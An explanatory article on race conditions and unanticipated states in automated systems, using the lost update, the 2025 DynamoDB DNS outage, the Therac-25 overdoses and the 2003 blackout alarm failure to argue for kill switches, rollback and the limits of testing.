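# Race conditions and unanticipated states in autonomous systems: why operators need kill switches and rollback

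## What are race conditions, unanticipated states and control loops?

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the design does not control. David Huffman used the term in 1954, in a doctoral thesis on electronic switching circuits. Race conditions now occur in cloud computing, electronic trading, medical devices and other systems in which several automatic processes share data or equipment. They are one way a system can enter an unanticipated state, which is a state it can reach in operation but for which its designers specified no correct behaviour.

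Operators of a system that acts quickly and by itself need a way to halt it, called a kill switch, and often a way to return it to an earlier state, called rollback. The need for both is easiest to see in a machine simple enough to describe completely, such as a lift with an automatic door.

### States, and the ones designers leave out

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next, including its stored data and its surroundings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) lists computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition as the five components of state. It places the surroundings outside the system's boundary, but including them is more useful for a machine in a building.

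A lift's door can be open, closing, closed or opening. Its car can be at rest, rising or descending, and a light beam across the doorway can be clear or interrupted. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, which together form the lift's state space. In 12 of them, the car moves while the door is not fully closed. The designer has to keep the lift out of those 12 and specify what it should do in the rest. One obvious rule is to hold the door open while something interrupts the beam, because a passenger may be standing there.

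The Society of Fire Protection Engineers' *Status of the Use of Elevators in Fires* reports that smoke in building fires also interrupted the light beam, which held the doors open and kept the car from leaving. This could happen without any part breaking. The lift was in one of its 12 permitted states, with its door open, its car at rest and its beam interrupted, and it followed its rule. The designers' 24 combinations did not distinguish between things that could interrupt the beam, so the lift responded to a lobby full of smoke as it would to a passenger with a suitcase. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure covers such cases, because a service can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

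The lift industry responded by specifying the missing behaviour. SFPE explains that on new and upgraded lifts, smoke detectors in the lobbies and machine rooms send every car to the exit floor, or to another floor if the fire is there. The doors then open and the lift locks itself out of service. For lifts without this automatic recall, the American safety code has a cruder rule, reproduced in Avire's *A17.1 2019 Code Requirments Operation of Hoistway and Car Doors* (2023). Door sensors that smoke or flame can affect must stop working once the doors have stayed open for 20 seconds after a signal to close. A slow passenger may still be in the doorway at that point. Corada's *A4.10 Elevators*, a note on older American accessibility rules, says the door may then begin to close, but that under the 1990 edition of the code a person could still stop it by pushing hard enough on its edge.

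The 12 forbidden states also need attention. In Tokyo in 2006, a lift car began to rise with its doors open and killed a high school student who was getting out with a bicycle. Investigators traced the accident to worn brake pads (Government of Japan, 2026). Worn pads make the state "door open, car rising" reachable, but a designer who relies on the brake can regard it as unreachable and specify no response to it. Japan amended its building rules in 2009 to require a separate device against such movement in every new lift, and the European Union has had a similar requirement since January 2012 (Rau, *European Lift Standard EN 81 Improves Safety*).

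### The lost update

A race condition can occur within a few billionths of a second, even in a program of one line.

Suppose two processes (programs in the course of running) share a counter that stands at 50, and each has to add one to it. The addition looks like a single act but takes three steps. The process reads the counter into its own private workspace, adds one there, and writes the result back. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, in *Concurrency* (2021), a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, trace what happens if the computer switches from one process to the other at a bad moment:

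| Step | Process A | Process B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 50 | | 50 |
| 2 | adds one, holds 51 | | 50 |
| 3 | | reads 50 | 50 |
| 4 | | adds one, holds 51 | 50 |
| 5 | | writes 51 | 51 |
| 6 | writes 51 | | 51 |

After two additions, the counter stands at 51 instead of 52. This error is called a lost update. Each process carried out its own instructions correctly, so an engineer who inspects either one alone will find nothing wrong.

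An interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of processes running at the same time can occur. Each process keeps its own three steps in order, so the only freedom lies in which three of the six positions belong to process A. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose them. For the total to come out right, one process must write before the other reads. Since reading is the first step and writing the last, one process must finish entirely before the other starts, and only two interleavings meet that condition: all of A and then all of B, or the reverse. The other 18 lose an update. (Longer programs have vastly more interleavings, which is one reason that testing does not settle the matter.)

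Although 18 of the 20 interleavings give the wrong result, the fault can be very rare in practice, because the interleavings are far from equally likely. A processor usually runs one process for a long stretch before it switches to another, and the switch seldom falls within the three instructions that update the counter. If the processes run on separate processors, they have to reach the counter within nanoseconds of each other. If each does so once a second, at a random moment, and the three steps take three nanoseconds in all, the two will overlap in about six seconds out of every billion, or roughly once in five years. Across a thousand machines running the same program, an overlap is likely about every two days. A program with such a fault can easily pass a month of tests on one machine and then fail in its first week of service.

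Classroom programs provoke race conditions on purpose using only addition. In Villanova University's *OSTEP Chapter 26* (2022), an instructor ran two processes that each added one to a shared counter 1,000 times, and got the correct total of 2,000. With 10,000 additions each, three runs gave 16,198, 13,548 and the correct 20,000. With 100,000 each, the counter reached only 102,446 out of 200,000, so nearly half the additions were lost. According to the printed logs, the two correct runs were ones in which process A finished before process B began, as often happens with short jobs.

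Those loss rates are far higher than ordinary software would show. *Race Conditions, Synchronization, and Mutexes*, a set of Brown University course notes, describes a variant closer to what an operator would see. Four processes each add ten million to a shared number, and the compiler, which translates the program for the machine, reduces each process's work to a single addition. The program seems to print the correct total of 40,000,000, but after many runs it sometimes prints 30,000,000 or 20,000,000 because one or two of the four additions have been lost.

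Delay makes race conditions more likely. The fault can occur only if a second process acts between the first one's read and its write. If something slows the first process, that gap can stretch from nanoseconds to minutes, as happened in the race that set off the Amazon outage of October 2025.

The usual remedy is a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. A process takes the lock before it reads the counter and releases it after it writes the new value. Other processes have to wait, so only the two harmless interleavings remain.

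### Data races and deadlock

Programmers have used terms for races loosely for decades. In *What Are Race Conditions*, Netzer and Miller found in 1992 that the research literature had no agreed meaning for "race condition" and at least half a dozen competing terms. The most important confusion is between race conditions and data races, which are narrower. University of Washington's *Race Conditions and Deadlock* defines a data race as two or more processes accessing the same memory location at the same time, with at least one of them writing and at least one using no synchronisation (such as a lock). The lost update above is both a data race and a race condition.

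A program can have a race condition without a data race, as Regehr shows with a bank transfer in *Race Condition vs. Data Race*. His program checks that the paying account holds enough money, adds the sum to the other account and then subtracts it from the first. If a separate lock protects each step, no data race is possible. But if the account holds 100 and two transfers of 80 start together, both can find 100 when they check the balance and go ahead, leaving the account at −60. Putting one lock around the whole transfer prevents this, because nothing can then happen between the check and the payment. Regehr also gives an example of a harmless data race, in which two processes mark an account as "active" without any lock. An auditor uses the mark to pick some active accounts to examine in the evening, and the race doesn't affect this because both processes write the same value.

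The distinction between data races and race conditions matters in practice. Tools can find data races automatically by monitoring which process accesses which memory, but to find a race condition, someone has to know what the program is supposed to guarantee, such as that no balance falls below zero. Some programming languages even prevent data races. According to corrode, a Rust consultancy, the safe part of Rust makes them impossible. A program written in safe Rust could still let an account be overdrawn, so an assurance that software is free of data races should comfort an operator only a little.

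Not every dependence on order is a fault. In Netzer and Miller's example, one bank teller enters a deposit and another enters a withdrawal on the same account, and which teller types faster may determine whether the program refuses the withdrawal. The bank accepts that, but it cannot accept a balance that neither order would produce.

Locks can themselves cause another problem, called deadlock. Suppose a transfer from account X to account Y locks X and then needs Y, while a transfer from Y to X locks Y and then needs X. Each waits forever for the lock the other holds. Deadlock depends on timing, so it can be as hard to reproduce as a lost update. But somebody eventually notices a deadlock because the transfers stop, whereas after a lost update the program keeps running with a wrong number and every monitor may look normal.

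### Control loops and the operator's remedies

A wrong number in memory does no harm until something acts on it, and in an automated system that is usually a control loop, a repeated cycle in which the system measures, decides, acts and measures again. Kubernetes' *Controllers* starts with the textbook example, a room thermostat. (Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of computers.) The temperature on the dial is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the current state closer to the desired one. Kubernetes manages computers in the same way. If a task needs ten copies of a program and only eight are running, a control loop has two more started and then checks again.

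Engineers use control loops widely because they correct many small faults before anyone notices them. But a loop acts only on what it measures. If a thermostat's sensor comes loose and drops onto a cold windowsill, the loop keeps measuring cold and heating the room, so the room gets hotter even though the loop is following its rule. Large systems run many control loops at once. In Kubernetes, one loop can act on what another has reported, so the steps of different loops can interleave just as the steps of two additions can.

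A system is autonomous if it acts on its own decisions, without anyone approving each action. This doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is, so a thermostat is autonomous, while an elaborate program that proposes trades for a person to confirm is not. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it while it runs. An operator who does not approve each action still has three remedies that apply to the loop as a whole.

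- Stop: the operator uses a kill switch, which is any control that quickly halts or disables automated activity, in whole or in part, and which ought to leave the system in a safe state, one where it can remain without causing unacceptable harm.
- Fall back: the operator (or the system itself) changes to a fallback mode, a simpler and more limited way of operating for times when nobody can trust normal operation.
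- Roll back: the operator returns software, configuration or data to an earlier version or saved state.

A lift that goes to the exit floor in a fire, opens its doors and locks itself out of service has stopped in a safe state. A lift that keeps running with a sensor that smoke can disrupt switched off is in a small fallback mode. Rollback is possible only if somebody has saved an earlier state. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides the methods for programs that exchange messages into those that use only saved states, called checkpoints, and those that also keep a log of events.

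Stopping the processes prevents further harm but does not repair harm already done. If the operator halts both processes just after the lost update, the counter will still be at 51 when they restart. To correct it, someone has to notice that 51 is wrong, still have the earlier value of 50, and run both additions again. The second attempt will probably succeed even if nobody has found the fault, because the timing that caused the error seldom recurs. Avižienis and colleagues therefore consider rollback adequate against "elusive" design faults, which are hard to reproduce, but not against solid ones, which recur on every attempt.

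## How can a race condition disable automation that normally works?

The Amazon outage of 19–20 October 2025 began when two copies of one program updated the same record in an unlucky order. The program had done this work for years, but this time the updates produced a state that none of the copies could repair, and engineers had to fix it by hand.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing to other companies, runs a database called DynamoDB. Customers use it directly, and many other AWS services depend on it. To connect, a computer looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. If DNS returns no address, the computer cannot connect, even if the database is working.

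### The empty address record

DynamoDB uses hundreds of load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests among servers, in each region. Their capacities change constantly, and the service has hundreds of thousands of DNS records to keep up to date, so Amazon automated the work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components of this automation. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, which lists the load balancers that should serve each endpoint (a name at which computers can reach the service) and their shares of the traffic. The Enactor enters the latest plan into Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently at separate sites in the region, so the work continues if one site fails.

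Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one by one, usually quickly. It waits and retries if another Enactor is updating the same endpoint.

On 19 October one Enactor had to wait far longer than usual. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a talk that Kazuya transcribed by machine in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each endpoint has a lock, and the team expected the three Enactors to fail to get it about equally often. That night the same Enactor failed several times in a row. It paused after each attempt, so it fell further behind while the Planner kept writing new plans.

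The table follows AWS's account of what happened next. The plan numbers are made up, as they were in Howard's talk.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks that plan 110 is newer than the last one applied, and it is | | 109 |
| 2 | waits and retries while the Planner writes plans 111 to 145 | | 109 |
| 3 | | checks plan 145 and applies it to every endpoint | 145 |
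| 4 | | starts a clean-up of plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 5 | writes plan 110 | | 110 |
| 6 | | deletes plan 110 because of its age | none |
| 7 | cannot apply any later plan | cannot apply any later plan | none |

The result of the check in step 1 was correct at the time, but it was out of date by step 5, and the Enactor did not check again. According to Howard, the designers had considered that an old plan might overwrite a newer one, and they accepted this because the next plan would soon correct it. They had not anticipated a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

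At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main endpoint in Northern Virginia lost all its addresses. Computers that looked up the name got an empty answer rather than an error message. Howard said that Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, worked normally throughout, but Amazon's automation had given it an empty record to publish.

The outage could still have been short, because the Enactors were running and fresh plans kept arriving, but a provision for rollback stopped them from applying those plans. So that an operator could quickly return to the previous plan, every update also changed a second record to point to the plan that had just been active. Both changes belonged to one transaction, so Route 53 had to make both or neither. With the active plan deleted, each Enactor tried to update the rollback record with no plan for it to point to. The code could not handle that, so the transaction failed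 and the good new plan was not applied.

Engineers identified the DNS record as the source of the trouble at 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes. Howard said it took that long because hundreds of alarms went off at once, and the one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among them. The records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which tired people found hard to tell apart. Many of the team's repair tools relied on the Enactor, the component that had failed, so the team fixed some of its tools first. It restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Some computers had stored the empty answer and kept failing until it expired, up to 15 minutes later.

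### The next twelve hours

AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours after the DNS record was repaired. Most of the outage therefore came from other automatic systems, which had entered bad states of their own while DynamoDB was unreachable.

One of them manages the physical servers behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. It holds a time-limited lease on each server, which records that the server is under its management, and it has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease from expiring. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so during the outage the leases ran out one after another. Virtual computers that were already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

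When DynamoDB returned, the lease managers tried to renew leases across the fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The managers were busy but made no progress. This was a metastable failure, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Its engineers cautiously tried several measures before limiting incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

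New virtual computers could now start, but the system that sends them their network settings also had a backlog, which lasted until 10:36 a.m. Amazon's Network Load Balancer, which distributes customers' traffic, regularly tests its machines and removes unhealthy ones from service. The backlog meant that it began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so it removed healthy machines when they failed one test and restored them when they passed the next. This constant switching overloaded the testing system, and the late results triggered an automatic failover that moved traffic away from entire sites.

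Failover is supposed to protect customers when a site actually fails, but here it removed working capacity. Engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m., all the healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

The customer support site's precaution against account system failures was too narrow. The site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond. But the account system responded with invalid data, and the support site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

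Amazon also stopped the Planner and Enactor worldwide. According to Kazuya's transcript, the shutdown was complete at 5:38 a.m. Pacific time, when the engineers knew there was a race condition but not exactly what it was. Every region ran the same design, so any of them could have failed the same way. The shutdown was tolerable because the components were separate, and DNS records stay as they are when there are no new plans. Amazon could no longer add capacity automatically, but it normally plans capacity weeks or months ahead. Engineers had a validated fix on 22 October, installed it in one region on 24 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

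### Check-then-act and its cures

Programmers call the fault shown in the table "check-then-act." A process checks a condition and then acts on the result, but the condition can change in between. The same fault caused the overdrawn bank account in Regehr's example.

Amazon's engineers used a lock on each endpoint so that only one Enactor at a time could write to it, and each write was a complete transaction. Neither the lock nor the transaction covered the check on the plan's age, which the Enactor made once, before it started updating the endpoints.

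The most direct fix is to make the check and the write one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. The Enactor would send a single instruction to write plan 110 only if the plan in force is older than 110. In step 5 the main endpoint already had plan 145, so the system holding the record would have rejected the write. This fix works only if that system accepts conditional instructions. Route 53 accepts a kind of condition, which Howard's team had used to build its lock. Every batch of changes began with an instruction to delete a lock record that exactly matched the Enactor's copy. If another Enactor had taken the lock, no matching record existed, so the deletion failed and Route 53 discarded the whole batch. The same method could probably have protected the plan number too.

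When a long time passes between reading and writing, programmers often use version numbers. A process notes the record's version when it reads it, works without blocking other processes, and submits its result with that number. The system accepts the result only if the record still has the same version, and then raises the number by one. This would also have blocked step 5, because the delayed Enactor had read version 109 and the record was by then at version 145. Comparing the record's contents instead is less safe, because a counter can go from 50 to 51 and back to 50 while a slow process is working, and the comparison would miss the change. The drawback of version numbers is that a refused process has to discard its work and start again from the current version, and if many processes compete, a slow one can be refused repeatedly.

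The third fix is to hold a lock from the check until the end of the action. If the delayed Enactor had locked all the endpoints in step 1, the second Enactor could not have started step 3, and plan 145 would have been applied after plan 110. But then one stuck Enactor could hold up every update, which defeats the purpose of having three Enactors. Designers therefore usually let locks expire, as Amazon's did. The same fault can then occur if a process pauses, loses its lock to another, and resumes as if it still held it. To prevent this, the write itself has to check that the process still holds the lock. The deletion at the start of each of Amazon's batches was meant to do this.

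According to Howard, other teams at Amazon keep their locks in DynamoDB, but his team couldn't, because the Enactors have to work when DynamoDB is down. The team considered a lock that covered several endpoints but rejected it as too complicated. A simpler option would have been to keep the separate locks and repeat the age check after obtaining each one. No other Enactor could then have changed the endpoint between the check and the write, so step 5 would have failed.

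Step 6 should have its own safeguard. The clean-up chose which plans to delete by age, and AWS does not mention any check for whether a plan was in use when it was deleted. A single atomic operation that deleted a plan only if it was not in use would have left plan 110 in force. Its addresses would have been out of date, but most would probably still have worked until the next plan replaced them.

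Some races are harmless because the requests involved only read data, so the slower answer can be ignored. DynamoDB, for example, deliberately sends two copies of certain internal requests to different machines and uses whichever answer comes back first. This doubles the load, but it keeps an occasional slow machine from delaying the result.

A running program can lack the known fixes for race conditions even when its design is correct. After the outage, Howard's team built a mathematical model of the design (the next section explains this technique) and found that the original design had been correct, but that the code had come to differ from it in small details over the years.

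### The Therac-25

In 1986, a check-then-act fault in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, killed two patients in Texas. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the machine, and eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) connects three of those accidents to two separate software faults. The causes of the other three remain unknown.

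The machine could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam or deeper tissue with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The danger came when the beam was set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons.

Most treatments used X-rays, so the operator at the cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, sometimes typed "x" out of habit when she meant "e". She would then move the cursor up, correct the letter and return to the bottom of the screen. Leveson and Turner explain what the software did in the meantime:

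1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, one task set a flag to mark the prescription as complete.
2. A second task saw the flag, read the mode as X-ray and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom line within those eight seconds.
4. The second task should have noticed the change, but an error made it look for edits only at the start of the eight seconds.
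5. A third task read the corrected mode and turned the turntable to the electron position.

The flag recorded that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, but the software took it to mean that the operator had finished. Nothing compared the beam settings with the turntable before the beam came on, and the screen displayed the corrected prescription. Leveson and Turner found the same weakness throughout the program, whose tasks shared variables and tested and set them in separate steps.

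On 21 March 1986 a man at Tyler was due to receive 180 rads and probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. It often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck him again. He died five months later. AECL's engineers ran tests for a day, could not reproduce the message and reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received an overdose and died from it within three weeks.

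The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then repeated what she had done until the message came back. The fault depended on typing speed, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. As a temporary measure, AECL asked every hospital to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open.

The other fault appeared in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before treatment, the software repeatedly ran a set-up routine, and another task checked the turntable only if a shared variable was above zero. The routine added one to the variable on each pass, which was supposed to keep it above zero until everything was ready. But the variable could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. According to Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, the operator pressed "set" at one of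 those moments, while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

This was a race condition too, since the outcome depended on when someone pressed a button. None of the fixes for check-then-act races would have prevented it; a lock around the variable, for example, would have protected a value that was already wrong. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed number above zero on each pass instead of adding one.

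An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same data-entry fault and injured nobody. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The Therac-20 had circuits, independent of the software, that monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on in an unsafe condition, regardless of the order in which the software's operations had run.

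AECL had decided not to duplicate all of those protections on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. After the Yakima accident, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, a restriction that lasted until August 1987. AECL added a separate turntable sensor and a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. An AECL manager said that changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them nine months after Tyler.

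Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. An interlock is a device that physically prevents an action unless certain conditions hold. Engineers have not fully followed this advice. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

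### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. Early that afternoon, the alarm software in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working without any sign of failure.

The software was part of XA/21, a control system made by GE Energy. Mike Unum, a manager there, described the fault in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). A coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds.

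The DynamoDB failure was obvious to everyone who tried to connect, but the alarm failure in Ohio was hard to notice because a control room without alarms looked the same as one with nothing to report. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of the industry's reliability council, puts the failure at 2:14 p.m. FirstEnergy's computer staff noticed nothing for 40 minutes, and its operators suspected nothing for more than 90, although they would normally have seen scores of routine alarms in that time. Starting at 3:05 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. Other utilities telephoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because their own screens seemed normal. After another line failed just before 4:06 p.m., nobody could realistically have stopped the blackout from spreading.

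Two standard recovery measures, switching to a backup server and restarting, failed to restore the alarms. The American and Canadian governments' investigative task force, quoted by eWeek, found that unprocessed alarms had probably helped to overload the main server, which failed at 2:41 p.m. All its programs then moved automatically to a backup server. The corrupted state moved with them, so the backup, which protects against a broken machine, did not fix the stalled alarm program. The backup failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff then restarted the servers without testing the alarms, which still did not work. NERC believes that a full test would have revealed this by 3:08 p.m., three minutes after the first of the three lines failed.

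NERC blames the blackout on more than the alarm software. It counts FirstEnergy's failure to cut back trees as a necessary cause, along with the lack of anything to detect that the alarms had stopped. That seems right. Locking the data structure would have prevented the corruption, but a simple periodic test alarm would have revealed any fault that silenced the system, including this one.

### How long the races stayed hidden

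| Race | In service before the first harm traced to it | From that harm to finding the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, data entry | about three years | under four weeks |
| Therac-25, counter | about four years | nine days |
| XA/21 alarms | over three million operating hours | about eight weeks |
| Amazon's Enactors | years | two days, including a validated fix |

The alarm fault was less rare than three million hours suggests. That is more than 340 years, but GE had sold the system to more than 100 utilities, so it amounts to less than three and a half years for each. The Therac-25 figures are also less certain than the table suggests. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration believed the counter fault had probably also caused an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, which AECL had blamed on a faulty switch. If he was right, the fault harmed somebody about 18 months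 earlier than the table shows, and AECL's wrong diagnosis left it in place.

Some of these races became more likely as conditions changed. With practice, the operator at Tyler had become quick enough to make a correction within eight seconds. At Amazon, most new plans came from routine, non-urgent changes in capacity and traffic, and Howard thought the race would never have been discovered if the Planner had produced fewer plans. A long record of safe operation is little evidence against a race if the timing of events has since changed.

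Hager and GE's engineers found the faults by controlling the timing. Hager learned to type fast enough to trigger the fault. GE's engineers had about a million lines of alarm code to search, so they inserted delays into the program while they fed it alarms. Howard's team pieced the sequence together from the logs of three systems, with help from an AI tool. The tool picked out a failure that occurred about a minute after the outage began. This failure was an effect, not the cause, but it helped the engineers work out where to look.

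FirstEnergy said it had installed a fix by 19 November 2003, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. Unum told The Register that GE had tested the product exhaustively and that he doubted more testing would have found the fault. But Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build dependable software, and that the industry kept repeating failures it could have learned from.

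## Why can designers not foresee or test every state?

Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have found the fault in FirstEnergy's alarms, and Peter Neumann thought known methods could have prevented such faults. Both may have been right. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what a concurrent system can do. Mathematical methods can cover far more, but they only check a description of the system against written requirements.

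### The number of interleavings

Two processes that each take three steps to update a counter can interleave in 20 ways. For n processes of k steps each, the number is

(nk)! / (k!)^n

The numerator is the number of possible orders of all nk steps. Each process must run its own k steps in sequence, which happens in only one in k! of those orders, so the formula divides by k! once for each process.

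| Processes | Steps each | Interleavings | Time to try them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 20 microseconds |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.6 trillion | 64 days |
| 4 | 10 | about 4.7 × 10²¹ | 149 million years |

Ten steps is very short for a real process, and the formula leaves out crashes and lost messages.

Counting interleavings also overstates the problem in one respect, because many interleavings lead to the same state. Three ten-step processes can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways, but each process can be at only 11 points (before its first step or after any of the ten), which gives 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions. Shared data increases the number of states, since the same positions can occur with different values in memory. Even so, a method that remembers which states it has already examined can skip most of the interleavings.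 An ordinary test runs whichever interleaving the machine happens to produce, often the same one every time.

Engineers can do better by controlling the order of events themselves. Amazon runs some of its distributed systems in a simulator that decides when each process runs and when each message arrives (Brooker and Desai, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*). Engineers can replay an order that caused trouble in the past or have the simulator try random ones. They also inject faults, because error-handling code rarely runs otherwise. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which incorrect handling of nonfatal errors triggered 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems examined. The Enactors' inability to handle a missing rollback plan was a fault of this kind.

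### What failure-free testing can show

Even a test with no failures only puts an upper bound on a program's failure rate. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. So after t hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/t. After 1,000 hours, that bound is about one failure every 333 hours.

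The usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner is less than one per billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this strict limit leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

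Testing many copies of a system at once does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

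These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant and that the test inputs resemble those of real use, in similar proportions. The tester must also recognise every failure, which is difficult when the only symptom is a slightly wrong number. Finally, the program must stay unchanged, because a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

The first two assumptions are especially doubtful for race conditions, because how often these occur depends on the load, the hardware and even the users' skill, as it did with the Therac-25.

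Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method, Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with the tester's prior beliefs. For a tester with no prior opinion, the probability that a program will survive a further t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To claim even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for only a thousand, a tester has to more or less believe the claim before testing begins.

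Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving testers with the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If 5,000 customers run the program, each of those faults will cause an error for one of them about once a year.

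Another hope was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that neither experiments nor arguments can justify assuming such independence at very high levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini doubt it because separate teams make similar errors and an input that is difficult for one version is likely to be difficult for the others. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

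Testing is much more practical for a system that seldom has to act. A flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so even a small chance of failure on each input adds up quickly. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it would need about 16 months of testing to show that it meets the same target.

For a kill switch, the relevant measure is the probability that it fails when somebody needs it. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let designers assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for software. Applying the 3/t rule to shutdowns instead of hours, demonstrating that figure takes 30,000 successful shutdowns, or about three weeks of testing if each takes a minute. An operator may therefore be able to measure how reliably a kill switch works even where nobody can measure the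 reliability of the system it stops. But the tests have to resemble real emergencies, including unanticipated ones, and no calculation can guarantee that they do.

Regulators have mostly accepted this limit on testing. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software standard, which gave guidance on good practice rather than a numerical target for software errors, because no available method could confirm that a target had been met. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, although it recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses both standards.

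### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach. Engineers often write the model in TLA+, a mathematical language designed by Leslie Lamport. They list the variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. Each action happens in one indivisible step. They also write invariants, which are statements that must be true in every reachable state, such as "no account is below zero."

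The checker begins at the starting state and tries every action possible there. It tests the invariants in each resulting state, then repeats the process from each state it has not seen before. If an invariant fails, it prints the sequence of actions that led to the failure.

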